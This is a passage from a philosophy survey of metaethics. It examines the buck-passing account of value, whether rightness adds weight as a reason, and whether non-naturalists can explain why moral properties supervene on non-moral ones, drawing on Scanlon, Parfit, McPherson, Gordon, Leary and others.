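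But nothing has changed for the neighbour, the brother or the concert. Anna has added two units of weight only because she noticed that 5 is more than 4. She could also have noticed that the reasons as a whole favour staying, by 6 to 5, and counted that as a further reason to stay. If verdicts add weight to the reasons behind them, any option that gets slightly ahead will get further ahead, and the final answer may depend on which verdict Anna counts first.

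People who still feel that a concert shouldn't stop Anna from doing the right thing can defend that view without giving rightness a weight. Perhaps moral reasons count for three times as much as personal ones, in which case driving wins by 15 to 14. Or perhaps the moral verdict is what Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, a reason to leave certain other reasons out of account. Anna should then ignore the concert, so driving wins by 5 to 4. The neighbour might also lose all trust in Anna if she stays, which would be a further reason to drive, with its own weight. These proposals all explain why the result changes, whereas simply adding 2 for rightness leaves no way to explain why the number should be 2 rather than 1 or 200.

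### Scanlon's buck-passing account

The best-known attempt to avoid giving goodness extra weight is the buck-passing account, which T. M. Scanlon proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this account, to be good is to have other properties that give us reasons to choose, admire or protect the thing. If a holiday resort is pleasant, its pleasantness is a reason to go there, and its goodness is not a further reason. The account is called "buck-passing" because it passes the role of providing reasons from goodness to the properties that make the resort good.

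In *Explaining Reasons*, Heuer (2006) finds two arguments in Scanlon. One is that goodness would be redundant as a reason, since the pleasantness of a resort already explains why we should go there. The other is that goodness can't be our only reason either, because things are good in so many different ways that no single property seems to provide the reason in every case. In *The buck passing account of value*, Stratton-Lake (2017) argues that if the buck-passing account is correct, saying that something is good is roughly saying that there is a reason to care about it. Treating this as another reason to care about it would be like treating the fact that there is an argument for a conclusion as another argument for the conclusion.

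Scanlon's first examples suggested that only natural properties give reasons. R. Jay Wallace objected that one of them, a resort's being pleasant, is already an evaluation, and Scanlon agreed. In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons* (2023), Scanlon says that the injustice of a practice can be a reason to change it, and that even goodness is sometimes a reason. A carpenter should choose a good hammer because of its balance and smooth handle. But someone buying it as a present for the carpenter won't be using it, and the right reason for them to buy it is that it has whatever a carpenter would have reason to want.

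All this is compatible with goodness being a distinct property, as Väyrynen shows in *Resisting the Buck-Passing Account of Value*. Scanlon makes a negative claim, that goodness gives no reasons, and a positive one, that goodness just is the property of having other, reason-giving properties. Someone can accept the negative claim, agree that good things always have such properties, and still hold that goodness is distinct from having them. Suikkanen, in *Buck-Passing Accounts of Value*, allows that the positive claim would neatly explain the negative one, but thinks this is only indirect support. The positive claim would also leave us with one fewer property to believe in.

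Even the positive claim would not rule out irreducible moral properties. Coffee makes people happy, but we can still ask whether that is a reason to drink it, just as we can ask whether coffee is good. Buck-passers explain goodness in terms of reasons and leave open what it is to be a reason. If being a reason is a non-natural property, as Derek Parfit thought, then non-naturalism is true of reasons even if it is false of goodness.

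### Is wrongness a reason?

Scanlon treated wrongness differently from goodness. On his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and he held that this fact is itself a strong reason not to do it. Critics answered that wrongness looks just as redundant as goodness. They argued that the cruelty of torturing people for fun is reason enough not to do it, without the further thought that such principles forbid it.

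In a 2003 paper, Philip Stratton-Lake suggested a way out for Scanlon, which was to stop treating wrongness as a reason. Cruelty would give us the reason not to torture, and contractualism would only say what the wrongness of torture consists in. McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, reply that this does not help. They compare three claims:

- **A.** Torturing people for fun is wrong.
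- **B.** Principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it.
- **C.** There are sufficient moral reasons not to do it.

Scanlon identifies the fact in A with the fact in B. McNaughton and Rawling think that a buck-passer about wrongness must also identify it with the fact in C. But then B is only a longer way of stating C, and the talk of principles is redundant too. Saying that the cruelty of torture is our reason not to reject a principle that forbids it seems to add nothing to saying that the cruelty is our reason not to torture.

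Stratton-Lake told McNaughton and Rawling in correspondence that the proposal was only to deny that wrongness is a reason, and did not require Scanlon to identify A with C. They think Scanlon cannot do the first without the second. This is hard to accept because, as Väyrynen points out about goodness, a property can fail to provide reasons without being the property of having reasons. A contractualist could also say that B helps to explain C. We have to compare the burdens a principle would place on different people to find out whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and that comparison may determine which moral reasons are sufficient. McNaughton and Rawling have a good objection to a contractualist who treats all three claims as reports of a single fact, but Scanlon could deny that wrongness is a reason without treating them that way.

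### Can a reason add no weight?

Parfit accepted most of the buck-passing account but thought that Scanlon went slightly too far. If a medicine is the best available, that is surely a reason to take it. Yet it would be odd to say that we have three reasons to take it, namely that it is the safest, the most effective and the best. Parfit concluded that the medicine's being best gives us a derivative reason, whose force comes entirely from the facts that make it best. In Anna's case, the rightness of driving could then be a reason to drive without changing the totals of 5 and 6.

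Stratton-Lake doubts that this is coherent. Suppose a medicine is good because it will bring down a fever. That it will bring down the fever and that it is good are different facts, so if both are reasons, there are two reasons. If the fact that it is good has no weight, it is "a normative reason with no normative force", which Stratton-Lake finds no more intelligible than a cause with no causal power. If it does have weight, we need to know why it does not increase the total.

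Parfit could appeal to Mark Schroeder, who denies that two reasons together must always be better than either alone. In his example, Ronnie likes dancing, and there will be dancing at a party. Each fact seems to be a reason for Ronnie to go, but the two together are no stronger than either alone. Stratton-Lake answers that the two facts may be parts of a single reason, or that Ronnie's love of dancing may explain why the dancing is a reason without being a reason itself.

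Schroeder also proposes that weight belongs to sets of reasons, and depends on how much weight it is correct to give them when deciding what to do. Stratton-Lake objects with the example of a judge who rules a piece of evidence inadmissible. The jury should then give it no weight, although it may still be a very strong reason to believe that the accused is guilty. This is a good objection to Schroeder's account of weight, but Parfit could do without that account.

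Stratton-Lake suggests that goodness gives you a reason only while you don't know what makes the thing good. Goodness would then be like muddy tyre tracks leading to a closed garage, which are evidence that the car is inside, and so that somebody is at home. But if you have already seen the car through the window, the tracks should not make you any more confident that somebody is at home.

The example seems to support Parfit more than Stratton-Lake. After you look through the window, the tracks are still a reason to think that somebody is at home, but they add nothing to the reason you already have. Stratton-Lake says much the same about the tracks, but holds that for someone who knows why a medicine is good, its goodness is a reason only "in the abstract". That restriction needs a separate argument, and the worry about weight provides one only if a reason must either weigh nothing or add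 to the total.

### Sharing the weight

Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, rejects that choice. A 200-pound statue and the 200-pound lump of clay it is made of do not weigh 400 pounds together, but the statue isn't weightless either. It shares its weight with the clay, and facts that count in favour of an action can share their weight in the same way.

Johnson King mainly objects that the redundancy argument rules out far too much. Suppose an action is right because it is fair, and fair because it gives resources to the people who need them most. If rightness cannot be a reason because fairness already is one, then fairness cannot be a reason either, because meeting the greatest need already is one. The argument would exclude the right-making features that buck-passers themselves want to treat as our reasons.

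The same problem arises outside morality. British supermarkets label some salads as containing three of the five portions of fruit and vegetables that people should eat each day. That is a reason to eat the salad, and so is the fact that it contains lettuce, cucumber and tomato. Someone who listed both facts without explaining the connection might misleadingly suggest that the salad contained six portions, but both facts would still be reasons to eat it. Which one we should mention depends on whether, for example, the listener is craving tomatoes or counting portions.

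For the same reason, Johnson King thinks rightness can be the natural reason to mention when someone doesn't know the details. Suppose a teacher finds racist leaflets all over campus and asks an expert how to respond in class. The expert says what the right thing to do is but has no time to explain why. If the teacher does it because it is right, that makes sense, unlike making a cup of tea whenever one sees a rabbit. A buck-passer who denies that rightness is a reason has trouble explaining the difference.

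Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, suggests that people who say they are doing something "because it is right" are indicating that their reason is moral rather than selfish, not offering rightness as the reason. This works well for someone who knows the reason but doesn't spell it out, and less well for the teacher, who has no idea what the underlying reason is. Buck-passers could say that the teacher acts on the fact that the action has some right-making feature or other. But as Johnson King points out, that fact is as redundant as rightness once we know the feature, so buck-passers would be readmitting the kind of reason they wanted to exclude.

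A statue has weight without adding any to the weight of its clay, which answers the charge that a reason that adds nothing must weigh nothing. But non-naturalists may not be able to use this comparison. We expect the statue to share the clay's weight because it consists of the clay, and non-naturalists deny that rightness consists of an action's non-moral features. Since they regard rightness as a real addition, they need a reason to think it would not add weight too.

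### Pearl the dog

Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar offer a way of deciding which reasons bring weight of their own. Suppose you are wondering whether to give a treat to Pearl, a short-haired German pointer. Consider these facts:

1. The treat will make Pearl very happy.
2. It will make Pearl happy.
3. It will make a sentient creature happy.
4. It will make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday.

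Each fact is a reason to give Pearl the treat. But if the treat's effect on her cholesterol were a slightly stronger reason not to, you could not outweigh it by adding up the facts on the list, because only one important thing is at stake, Pearl's happiness. Maguire and Snedegar call a reason load-bearing if it contributes weight of its own. Here the load-bearing reason is plausibly that the treat will make Pearl happy. The other facts are derivative reasons, which count in favour of the treat only because of how they relate to that one.

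A load-bearing reason need not be the most basic fact in other respects. Suppose you have promised your sister to make somebody smile, and squirting water at Jack would make Jill smile. The fact that Jill will smile is more basic than the fact that somebody will smile, because it makes the second fact true. But you promised to make *somebody* smile, so the load-bearing reason to squirt Jack is that somebody will smile.

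It is harder to say in general which reasons add weight of their own. If pressing a button would give Bill two equally good vaccines against the same disease, the case for pressing it is no stronger than if it would give him one. If the button would instead give one vaccine to Bill and the other to Bob, we should count both. Under a principle that we should simply prevent suffering in sentient creatures, these two vaccinations would wrongly count as one reason. We could revise the principle to count each person separately, but then two vaccines for Bill against different diseases would wrongly count as one reason. A single fact can also count twice. If going to the shop will let you buy doughnuts, that may be a reason to go both because you would enjoy one and because your mother would.

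Maguire and Snedegar therefore think that we have to settle such questions partly by asking what matters morally. We can't settle them by counting facts or properties. Making Pearl happy and making a sentient creature happy are different properties, but they don't each add separate weight.

A non-naturalist can say the same about Anna. The neighbour's need is the basic reason to drive, and the rightness of driving is a derivative reason or no reason at all. A non-naturalist might even reverse the order and treat rightness as the basic reason, because what ultimately matters is doing what is right. The moral reasons would then count only through rightness, and together they favour driving by a margin of 1. The concert still counts against driving by 2, so Anna still has more reason to stay. She makes a mistake only if she counts the neighbour's need and the promise in full and then adds extra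 weight for the balance between them.

The objection about reasons therefore shows that nobody should count the same weight twice. Non-naturalists can accept this, because two properties can exist even if there is only one weight to count.

### Would the extra property be idle?

Jackson imagines someone who sees that an action will kill many people and save nobody, but thinks that this isn't enough to justify avoiding it. This person thinks the action's having an extra property that only ethical words can pick out is what really matters. We could hardly take such a person seriously, because the deaths are more than enough to justify avoiding the action. Allan Gibbard similarly argues that we decide to help people because of what it will do for them, and don't also have to see which action has a non-natural property.

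Even if the extra property shares its weight with the deaths, so that nobody counts anything twice, Jackson can still ask what would be missing if the property did not exist.

Chappell agrees with Jackson that the deaths provide the justification, but thinks that the extra property has another role. The non-moral fact that the action will kill many people and save nobody is distinct from the fact that this counts decisively against the action. Killing many people and saving nobody is to be avoided, while saving many and harming nobody is to be pursued, and a non-naturalist thinks that this difference in importance is real and is not itself a non-moral difference. On Chappell's view, moral properties "mark" which non-moral features matter and how, and we can respond to those features without having to care about the mark.

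In one of Chappell's examples, you know everything about the psychology of chickens, including how each moment of a chicken's mental life is connected to the next. You might still wonder whether a chicken has an interest in going on living, so that killing it painlessly would harm it. You already have all the information about chickens, but you want to know which of those facts matter.

This is a good answer to the charge that a moral property would have no role, but it doesn't show that only a non-natural property could fill that role. Jackson argues that wrongness is a non-moral property, because some non-moral property must be necessarily coextensive with it. If he is right, you could know all about chickens in psychological terms and still be unsure whether the same facts fit a moral description. His objection goes further than the worry about double-counting because it requires the non-naturalist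 to say what role the moral property has and why nothing in the non-moral base could fill it.

### Does wrongness rest on the wrong thing?

In *Non-Naturalism*, Suikkanen tells a non-naturalist version of Kripke's story about God. After fixing the natural facts, God must also add the moral properties and laws that connect them to the natural ones. This raises the disturbing question of whether genocide would have been acceptable if God had stopped at the natural facts.

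Some philosophers think non-naturalism is morally mistaken on this point. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, Erdur argues that it is a moral mistake to base our obligations on an independent moral reality. Genocide is wrong because of the suffering and loss it involves, whether or not it is also an independent moral fact that they are bad. Erdur answers "Neither" to the question of whether wrongness ultimately depends on our attitudes or on something independent of them.

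Hayward (2019), in *Immoral realism*, makes a related complaint about Parfit's claim that nothing matters if there are no non-natural facts. Non-natural facts have no effects, so our experience would be the same without them. Someone who accepts Parfit's claim must therefore allow that they could be right about every natural fact concerning their partner and still be wrong that their partner matters. Hayward finds it morally objectionable to make our commitments depend on whether there are non-natural facts.

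Matthew Bedke asks what discovery could convince anyone that causing intense pain for fun is right. It is hard to believe that learning about a non-natural property could. In a passage that Chappell quotes, Bedke says that such an action surely matters because it causes pain, rather than because of some non-natural property.

The usual reply is that "Why is genocide wrong?" can mean two things. It can mean "Which features make genocide wrong?", and the answer is the suffering and the loss. It can also mean "What does being wrong consist in?", and non-naturalists answer that it consists in having the property of wrongness, which can't be explained in other terms. *Normative vs Metaethical (constitutive) Wrong-making (2015)*, a blog post responding to Erdur, draws this distinction in its title, and Chappell uses the distinction against Bedke. Non-naturalists can give the same answer as everyone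 else to the first question, so they don't have to say that the victims' suffering matters any less.

This answers the simplest version of the complaint, because a non-naturalist who says that the suffering makes genocide wrong isn't offering a non-natural property as a rival explanation. But it doesn't fully answer Hayward, who asks what we should conclude if the property turns out not to exist.

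Chappell considers a trustworthy oracle who says that pain has no non-natural properties. A non-naturalist could respond by giving up non-naturalism rather than concluding that pain isn't bad. Similarly, someone who thinks that consciousness is non-physical could give up that theory on learning that everything is physical, without deciding that nobody is conscious. This seems the right way to respond, but it isn't available to anyone who, like Parfit, insists that nothing would matter without non-natural facts. Chappell's non-naturalists have to be more confident that pain is bad than that their own theory is true.

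Chappell also holds that basic goods and evils, such as pain, are necessarily good or bad, so God could not have made a world with all our suffering in which that suffering wasn't bad. If so, suffering matters without any further decision to make it matter. But non-naturalists hold that badness is distinct from every property in the non-moral base, so they have to explain why suffering can never occur without being bad.

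## If rightness is an extra property, why can it never vary on its own?

David Enoch, who defends non-naturalism, holds that moral and natural properties are "just too different" to be the same, and Derek Parfit compared them to rivers and sonnets. We don't need to study rivers to know that none will turn out to be a sonnet. Many non-naturalists find it equally clear that the badness of an experience could not turn out to consist in which nerves are firing.

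Very different properties usually vary independently. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Supervenience of the Normative and the Autonomy of Essence*, give the example of being red and being square. Some things are both, some are only one and some are neither, and if someone told us that every possible red thing was square, we would want to know why. Suppose for simplicity that pain is always bad. If pain and badness are at least as different as colour and shape, there should be a possible toothache exactly like yours, with the same causes and effects, that isn't bad. Yet most non-naturalists accept supervenience, so they think no such toothache is possible.

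### Hume's dictum

The simplest way to turn this into an objection is to appeal to Hume's dictum, the principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. If pain necessitates badness, the dictum implies that the two are not distinct, so non-naturalism is false.

The dictum as stated has easy counterexamples. Being scarlet and being red are different properties, since a crimson cushion is red but not scarlet, yet nothing can be scarlet without being red. In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson (2011) therefore looks for a stronger notion of distinctness. Two properties are "discontinuous" if they are not identical, neither reduces to the other, and they don't belong to the same broad kind. Scarlet and red are both colours, so they are not discontinuous, and the link between them is unsurprising.

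A drinks machine is a less obvious case. Someone could build one from steel, plastic or even mud brick, so being a drinks machine is not identical to being any particular arrangement of materials. But some arrangements guarantee that a can will come out whenever someone puts in a dollar, which is all it takes to be a drinks machine. Some non-naturalists, including Russ Shafer-Landau, have suggested that moral properties depend on non-moral ones in a similar way. McPherson replies that we understand the drinks machine link only because being a drinks machine is a matter of what the thing causes, and we expect physical arrangements to settle that. Nobody feels that a drinks machine is "just too different" from its parts to be a physical object, whereas non-naturalists do feel this way about badness and nerves.

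### Two restricted versions

Gordon (2023) argues in *Resurrecting the Hume’s Dictum argument against metaethical non-naturalism* that philosophers gave up on Hume’s dictum too soon, and offers two narrower versions of it.

One version concerns fundamental properties, which don't reduce to anything else. It follows from a theory of possibility associated with David Armstrong, on which any pattern of fundamental properties is possible. Imagine a world with just two objects, each of which may have or lack two fundamental properties, P and Q. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, and in four of them nothing has Q. Those four cover every possible pattern of P: both objects have it, only the first, only the second, or neither. So any pattern of P could occur without Q.

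Now let N be the complete pattern of fundamental non-moral properties in our world, and suppose that badness is a further fundamental property. Writing ◇ for "in at least one possible world", we get two claims that cannot both be true:

- □(N → something is bad), by global supervenience, since some things in our world are bad.
- ◇(N and nothing is bad), by the restricted dictum.

Anyone who accepts both principles must therefore deny that badness is fundamental and distinct from everything in N.

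Gordon admits that the problem about scarlet and red might return at the fundamental level. For example, having mass and having a mass of exactly one kilogram might both be fundamental, and nothing could have the second without the first. One solution is to exempt pairs of properties in which one is a specific type of the other. The argument against non-naturalism would still work, because non-naturalists don't think that pain is a type of badness in the way that scarlet is a type of red.

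Non-naturalists can still reject Armstrong's theory. It is attractive mainly because it gives a simple and systematic account of what is possible, but they can say that it is too simple because moral properties are an exception. Their own account of possibility would then be more complicated than their opponents', which is a reason against their view but doesn't refute it.

In Gordon's other version, if we can conceive of a pattern of properties, then that pattern could occur without any properties discontinuous with it. The model is the philosophy of mind, where dualists hold that consciousness is a different kind of thing from anything physical. Many of them appeal to zombies, imaginary creatures physically exactly like us but without experiences, and Gordon knows of no dualist who denies that zombies are conceivable. If badness is just as different from the non-moral base, we should be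 able to conceive of a toothache that matches yours in every non-moral way but isn't bad.

Many non-naturalists will say that they can't conceive of this. Gordon replies that they are assuming what is in dispute, that badness can be both discontinuous with the non-moral and inseparable from it. But the comparison with dualism gives them little reason to concede. People often become dualists because they find zombies conceivable, so dualists' agreement on this point is unsurprising and is little evidence about other subjects.

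Another argument appeals to essences, which are facts about what it is to be a certain thing. The essences of a toothache's non-moral features don't include anything about badness. According to non-naturalists, the essence of badness doesn't make those features sufficient for badness either. So nothing in the essence of either rules out having one without the other. This is more persuasive than the comparison with zombies, but it assumes that only essences limit what we can conceive. Someone who finds it self-evident that agony is bad, whatever the essences of the two, has no reason to accept that assumption.

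### Unexplained necessities

McPherson's own objection relies on a weaker principle than Hume's dictum. A necessary connection is brute if it has no explanation. The objection then runs as follows:

1. The moral supervenes on the non-moral.
2. Non-naturalists must treat this as a brute necessary connection between discontinuous properties.
3. Commitment to such connections counts significantly against a theory.

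Reductive realists don't face this problem. If being bad is the same property as being painful, it is no more puzzling that the two always go together than that water is always found with H₂O.

The principle in step 3 is weaker than Hume's dictum in two ways. Non-naturalists can escape the objection by explaining the connection, and if they can't, their theory may still have enough advantages to make up for leaving it unexplained. Gordon thinks that critics who allow for explanations end up playing "whack-a-mole", since they have to refute each new one and can never be sure that the next will fail. Under Hume's dictum, a necessary connection between discontinuous properties would be objectionable even if someone had explained it. But if a non-naturalist could explain why pain has to be bad, it would be strange to keep objecting that the two are too different to be connected.

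Some answers explain very little. Shafer-Landau, for example, has suggested that certain non-moral properties "metaphysically must give rise to" a moral property. As McPherson points out, this only states the connection that needs explaining.

### Could moral laws explain the connection?

A better idea is that there are general moral laws, which combine with non-moral facts to explain particular moral facts. Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, defend a view of this kind, and Scanlon and Enoch have each proposed something similar. In the case of your toothache, the explanation would be:

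- **Non-moral fact:** your toothache is painful.
- **Moral law:** pain is bad.
- **Moral fact:** your toothache is bad.

In Scanlon's version, there are "pure" facts about which considerations would be reasons for which people in which circumstances. One is that if doing something would cause you pain, that is a reason for you not to do it. Together with the ordinary fact that biting on ice would hurt you, this explains the "mixed" fact that you have a reason not to bite on ice.

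If moral laws hold in every possible world, supervenience follows quickly. Let L be the law that pain is bad:

1. □L
2. □(L → every painful experience is bad)
3. Therefore, □(every painful experience is bad)

The same reasoning applies to other moral laws. The laws never vary, so moral facts about particular cases can vary only if the non-moral facts do. Fogal and Risberg conclude that philosophers have paid too much attention to supervenience and should have asked about the laws instead.

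Step 2 just applies the law to its instances, so the interesting necessity in the conclusion comes from step 1, and nobody has explained why L holds in every possible world. Fogal and Risberg acknowledge as a drawback that non-naturalists will still be committed to some brute necessary connections. They think these connections are easier to accept than the original one, because a single law at least explains why all the instances agree, whereas it would be very odd if pain and badness went together in every possible world with nothing behind the correlation. This is some progress, but McPherson would still count it against a view that it needs a law joining two discontinuous properties in every possible world.

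Bhogal, in *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*, is willing to accept unexplained necessary connections, but has a different objection to explaining supervenience by a moral law. Suppose the law had been that only undeserved pain is bad. Some experiences that are actually bad would then not have been bad, but two cases still could not have differed only in badness. The actual law therefore makes no difference to whether the moral supervenes on the non-moral, so in Bhogal's view it does not explain why it does. Citing the law would be like explaining why Putnam's square peg doesn't fit a round hole by describing each of its atoms, when only its shape matters.

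A defender of moral laws might answer that L could not have been false, so there is no point in asking what would have followed if it had been. But we seem to understand such questions in other subjects. For example, if diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have conducted electricity better, even though nothing with different bonds could have been diamond.

According to Bhogal, the form of moral laws does make a difference. Together, the laws determine the moral status of every case from its non-moral facts. If they are also necessary, that is enough to explain supervenience. But it is hard to see why a non-naturalist should expect laws of this form. The laws that govern electric charge mostly connect it with other physical properties. If moral laws were like that, they would connect moral properties only with each other, as in "vicious actions are wrong", and nothing would tie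 moral properties to non-moral facts. So we now have to ask why moral laws always lead back to non-moral facts, which is much the same puzzle as why the moral can't vary on its own.

Laws of any other form would be useless, because we couldn't learn from them how to treat people who are in pain. A non-naturalist might point this out, but it doesn't explain why there couldn't be useless moral laws. Bhogal suggests that non-naturalists would do better to say that it is part of the essence of moral properties to depend on non-moral ones through general principles. In that case the explanation comes from the essences rather than from the laws that pain is bad or that lying is wrong.

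### Is a toothache bad because it hurts?

Moral laws are also a problem for non-naturalists who answer the moral complaint by saying that suffering, not a non-natural property, makes genocide wrong. If suffering explains the wrongness only with the help of a law, it is not the whole explanation. The critic can again object that a toothache is bad because it hurts, not because it hurts and there is a moral law about pain.

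Selim Berker's account of moral principles avoids this problem. Berker holds that the painfulness of your toothache fully explains its badness, and that "pain is bad" merely summarises many such explanations. Fogal and Risberg object that this leaves supervenience unexplained. Even if painfulness fully explains why your toothache is bad, it doesn't follow that a neighbour's identical toothache is bad, because that is a separate fact with its own explanation. It would take what they call a "modal miracle" for all these explanations to match in every possible world.

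So non-naturalists seem to face a conflict. If pain explains badness by itself, they can answer the moral complaint but can't use laws to explain supervenience. If pain explains badness only together with a law, they can explain supervenience but have a weaker answer to the complaint.

Fogal and Risberg offer a partial solution by distinguishing what grounds a fact from the law that connects the ground to the fact. A law of physics helps to explain why a stone broke a window, but the law didn't break the window. Similarly, a non-naturalist can say that only the hurting makes your toothache bad, although a law connects its hurting with its badness, and this fits how we ordinarily talk. However, the distinction doesn't answer Hayward's question about what we should conclude if there were no non-natural facts. If the toothache's badness depends on a non-natural law, then without that law the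 toothache would seem not to be bad. The natural reply is that the law holds necessarily, but non-naturalists still haven't explained that necessity.

### Explanations from essence

Some explanations seem to need no further explanation. If someone asks why every triangle has three sides, we can say that having three sides is part of what it is to be a triangle, and it would be odd to ask for more. If facts about essence explained why pain is bad, that explanation might be just as complete.

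McPherson uses a definition of what it is to be a reason to show why a simple attempt fails. The equivalent for badness would be that to be bad is to be painful and to have a special non-natural character, C. When we define a bachelor as an adult, unmarried male, each part of the definition can occur without the others, since there are married men and unmarried women. But C can't combine with anything except pain, and if all pain is bad, pain can't occur without C. The definition therefore explains the link between pain and badness only by introducing an equally mysterious link between pain and C, a problem McPherson calls "bruteness revenge".

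Stephanie Leary has a more ingenious proposal. She agrees that badness is a pure moral property, whose essence doesn't include any non-moral conditions that are sufficient for it. But she thinks that there may also be hybrid properties, whose essences link them both to non-moral properties and to pure moral ones. Pain might be one of these. In the example that Toppinen (2017), in *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience*, quotes from Leary, the essence of pain includes two facts:

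- **(a)** If someone's C-fibres are firing, they are in pain.
- **(b)** If an experience is painful, it is bad.

C-fibres are nerve fibres that philosophers often use as a stand-in for whatever physical process underlies pain. By (a), their firing guarantees pain, and by (b), the pain guarantees badness. Leary compares hybrid properties to double-sided tape that sticks the moral onto the natural. She also denies that the essences are brute, because she thinks facts about essence aren't the sort that could have an explanation, so it is a mistake to ask why they hold. Similarly, 2 + 2 = 4 has no cause because it isn't the sort of fact that could have one, whereas the Big Bang may have no cause because nothing came before it.

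David Faraci objects that even if pain is bad by its nature, we still need to know why nothing could be bad without having some hybrid property. If something could, Leary's account would not rule out two such things differing only in badness. Toppinen makes a related point about (a). If an alien without C-fibres could feel pain, then the essence of pain must also include the alien's physiology, and that of every other creature that could feel pain. Otherwise, two physically identical aliens might differ in whether they were in pain, and therefore in whether things were bad for them in the relevant way. As McPherson and Plunkett read her, Leary would reply to Faraci that all necessities come from essences, including the necessity that anything bad has some hybrid property. That reply relies on there being exactly the right essences and no others.

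Toppinen doubts that there are any hybrid properties. Retributivists believe that it is good for people who have done terrible things to suffer. Even if they are wrong, they know what pain is like, and they may know all the neuroscience. Their mistake is about morality, not about what pain is, so it is hard to believe that badness is part of pain's essence. People can be wrong about essences, and for most of history nobody knew that water was H₂O. But anyone who understands the word "water" can see that it refers to some kind of stuff whose makeup we might have to discover. Nothing about the word "pain" similarly suggests that pain has a hidden moral component.

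Other candidates do no better. A retributively unjust punishment does seem wrong by its very nature, but a link with the non-moral facts doesn't seem to be part of the essence of retributive injustice. Someone who thinks that nobody has free will, and so that no punishment can be just or unjust in this sense, still seems to understand perfectly well what retributive injustice is, even if they are mistaken and punishing the innocent is always unjust. In Toppinen's view, explanations from essence work when having one property is nothing over and above having the other, as when someone is a parent because they have a daughter. Non-naturalists deny that pain and badness are related in this way.

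McPherson and Plunkett allow that facts about essence may need no explanation, but argue that we still need a reason to believe in them. If hating broccoli were part of George's essence, there might be no further question about why he hates it, but that would be a very bad reason to think that hating broccoli is part of his essence. So they propose a broader version of the principle about brute necessities, which counts against any theory in which an unexplained fact stops discontinuous properties from combining freely. Leary's hybrid properties fall under this principle even if facts about essence are not brute. When we learn that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, we see how water fits in with the rest of the physical world. If the essence of pain combined nerves and non-natural badness, it would do the opposite, because it would put two radically different kinds of thing into a single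 nature.

Leary could respond that pain shows the two are less different than they seem, but then it is doubtful that her theory is still non-naturalist. A similar doubt applies to Corradini's view. *Essentialism and Nonnaturalist Normative Supervenience* (Corradini 2017) explains supervenience through essences without using hybrid properties. On Gordon's reading, Corradini allows the essence of a moral property to include non-moral conditions that are sufficient for it, so the nature of badness could itself guarantee that pain is bad. That would explain the connection, but Gordon, unlike Corradini, considers such a view naturalist.

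### Is "pain is bad" a conceptual truth?

Philip Stratton-Lake and Brad Hooker have offered an explanation of supervenience on behalf of the buck-passing account. They argue that it is a conceptual truth, like the truth that bachelors are unmarried, that if you have a reason to care about something, then something provides that reason. If you have a reason to get rid of your toothache, its painfulness provides the reason. They conclude that the reason supervenes on the painfulness and that there is nothing more to explain. But this conceptual truth only guarantees that every reason has some source. Supervenience requires that whatever provides a reason in one case also provides one in any exactly similar case, and that doesn't follow.

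McPherson has a more general objection to explanations like this. If we introduce the word "kats" to refer to cats and declare that "all kats wear hats" is true by definition, our declaration doesn't make any cat wear a hat. Similarly, if "pain" and "bad" already have fixed meanings, "pain is bad" can be a conceptual truth only if something about pain and badness makes it true. A reductive realist can say that badness and painfulness are the same property, but a non-naturalist needs another answer.

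Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau defend the bolder proposal that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths. One of their examples is that it is wrong, at least other things being equal, to slaughter people for fun. Similarly, we might say that anyone who thinks agony is not bad in any way has not fully grasped the concept of badness. On their view, concepts are abstract objects with natures of their own, rather than rules we made up, so the example of the cats does not refute them directly. But they still have to explain why non-natural properties in the world are arranged as these concepts require.

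Their proposal also covers too few cases. It is most plausible for claims that hardly anyone would dispute, but supervenience also applies to disputed cases. Retributivists and their opponents can both understand the word "bad" and still disagree about whether deserved pain is bad. Whoever is right, two exactly similar cases of deserved pain must be alike in badness, and no conceptual truth about agony or slaughter explains why.

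Enoch uses moral norms, or laws, to explain why particular non-moral features, such as painfulness, go with particular moral ones, and our moral concepts to explain why the moral supervenes on the non-moral at all. This avoids Bhogal's objection that the content of the laws makes no difference to the general thesis of supervenience. But our concepts might explain only why we would refuse to *call* one of two identical toothaches bad and the other not. Non-naturalists believe that badness is a real property that does not depend on how we think, so they also need to explain why badness itself is never present in only one of the toothaches.

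### How much does one more brute necessity cost?

None of these proposals explains why pain must be bad without relying on another connection that seems just as much in need of explanation. Non-naturalists may reply that every theory has to leave something unexplained. As Shafer-Landau points out, once physicists have found the most fundamental laws of nature, nobody expects them to explain why those laws hold. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" reply, because it defends a view by arguing that more respectable views have the same fault.

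McPherson answers that accepting unexplained facts is different from accepting unexplained necessary connections between discontinuous properties. Most philosophers think that the laws of physics could have been different, so those laws are not necessary in the relevant sense. The best parallel is probably mathematical Platonism, the view that numbers are real but abstract objects, because Platonists do seem to be committed to unexplained necessities. But mathematics is perhaps our greatest collective success in acquiring knowledge, so McPherson thinks the parallel shows at most that such necessities are acceptable in a very successful subject.

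It is also not obvious that any of these other views has quite the same fault. Dualism about the mind belongs on the list too, since dualists believe in laws that connect brain states with experiences.

| Claim | Holds in every possible world? | Connects discontinuous properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental laws of physics | Usually thought not | No |
| Seven is prime | Yes | No |
| Dualist laws linking brains and experiences | Usually thought not | Yes |
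| Pain is bad, according to non-naturalists | Yes | Yes |

Only the last claim combines both features. A Platonist could reply that some mathematical claims do too. If there are two apples on a plate and two more beside it, the number of apples has to be four, and this connects ordinary fruit with an abstract object. If this is a brute necessity between discontinuous things, morality is not the only domain with such necessities. But many philosophers take this sort of example as a reason to doubt Platonism.

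Enoch has suggested that non-naturalists could admit that positing a brute necessity counts against their view but deny that it counts heavily. McPherson concedes that it is difficult to argue about how much it should count. The only way would be to go through the other areas of philosophy and ask whether we would accept brute necessities as solutions to their problems. Most of us would not be satisfied if dualists explained why minds depend on brains just by declaring the connection necessary. McPherson suspects that anyone who accepted such explanations would end up believing in so many irreducible things that non-naturalism about morality would no longer be a distinctive view.

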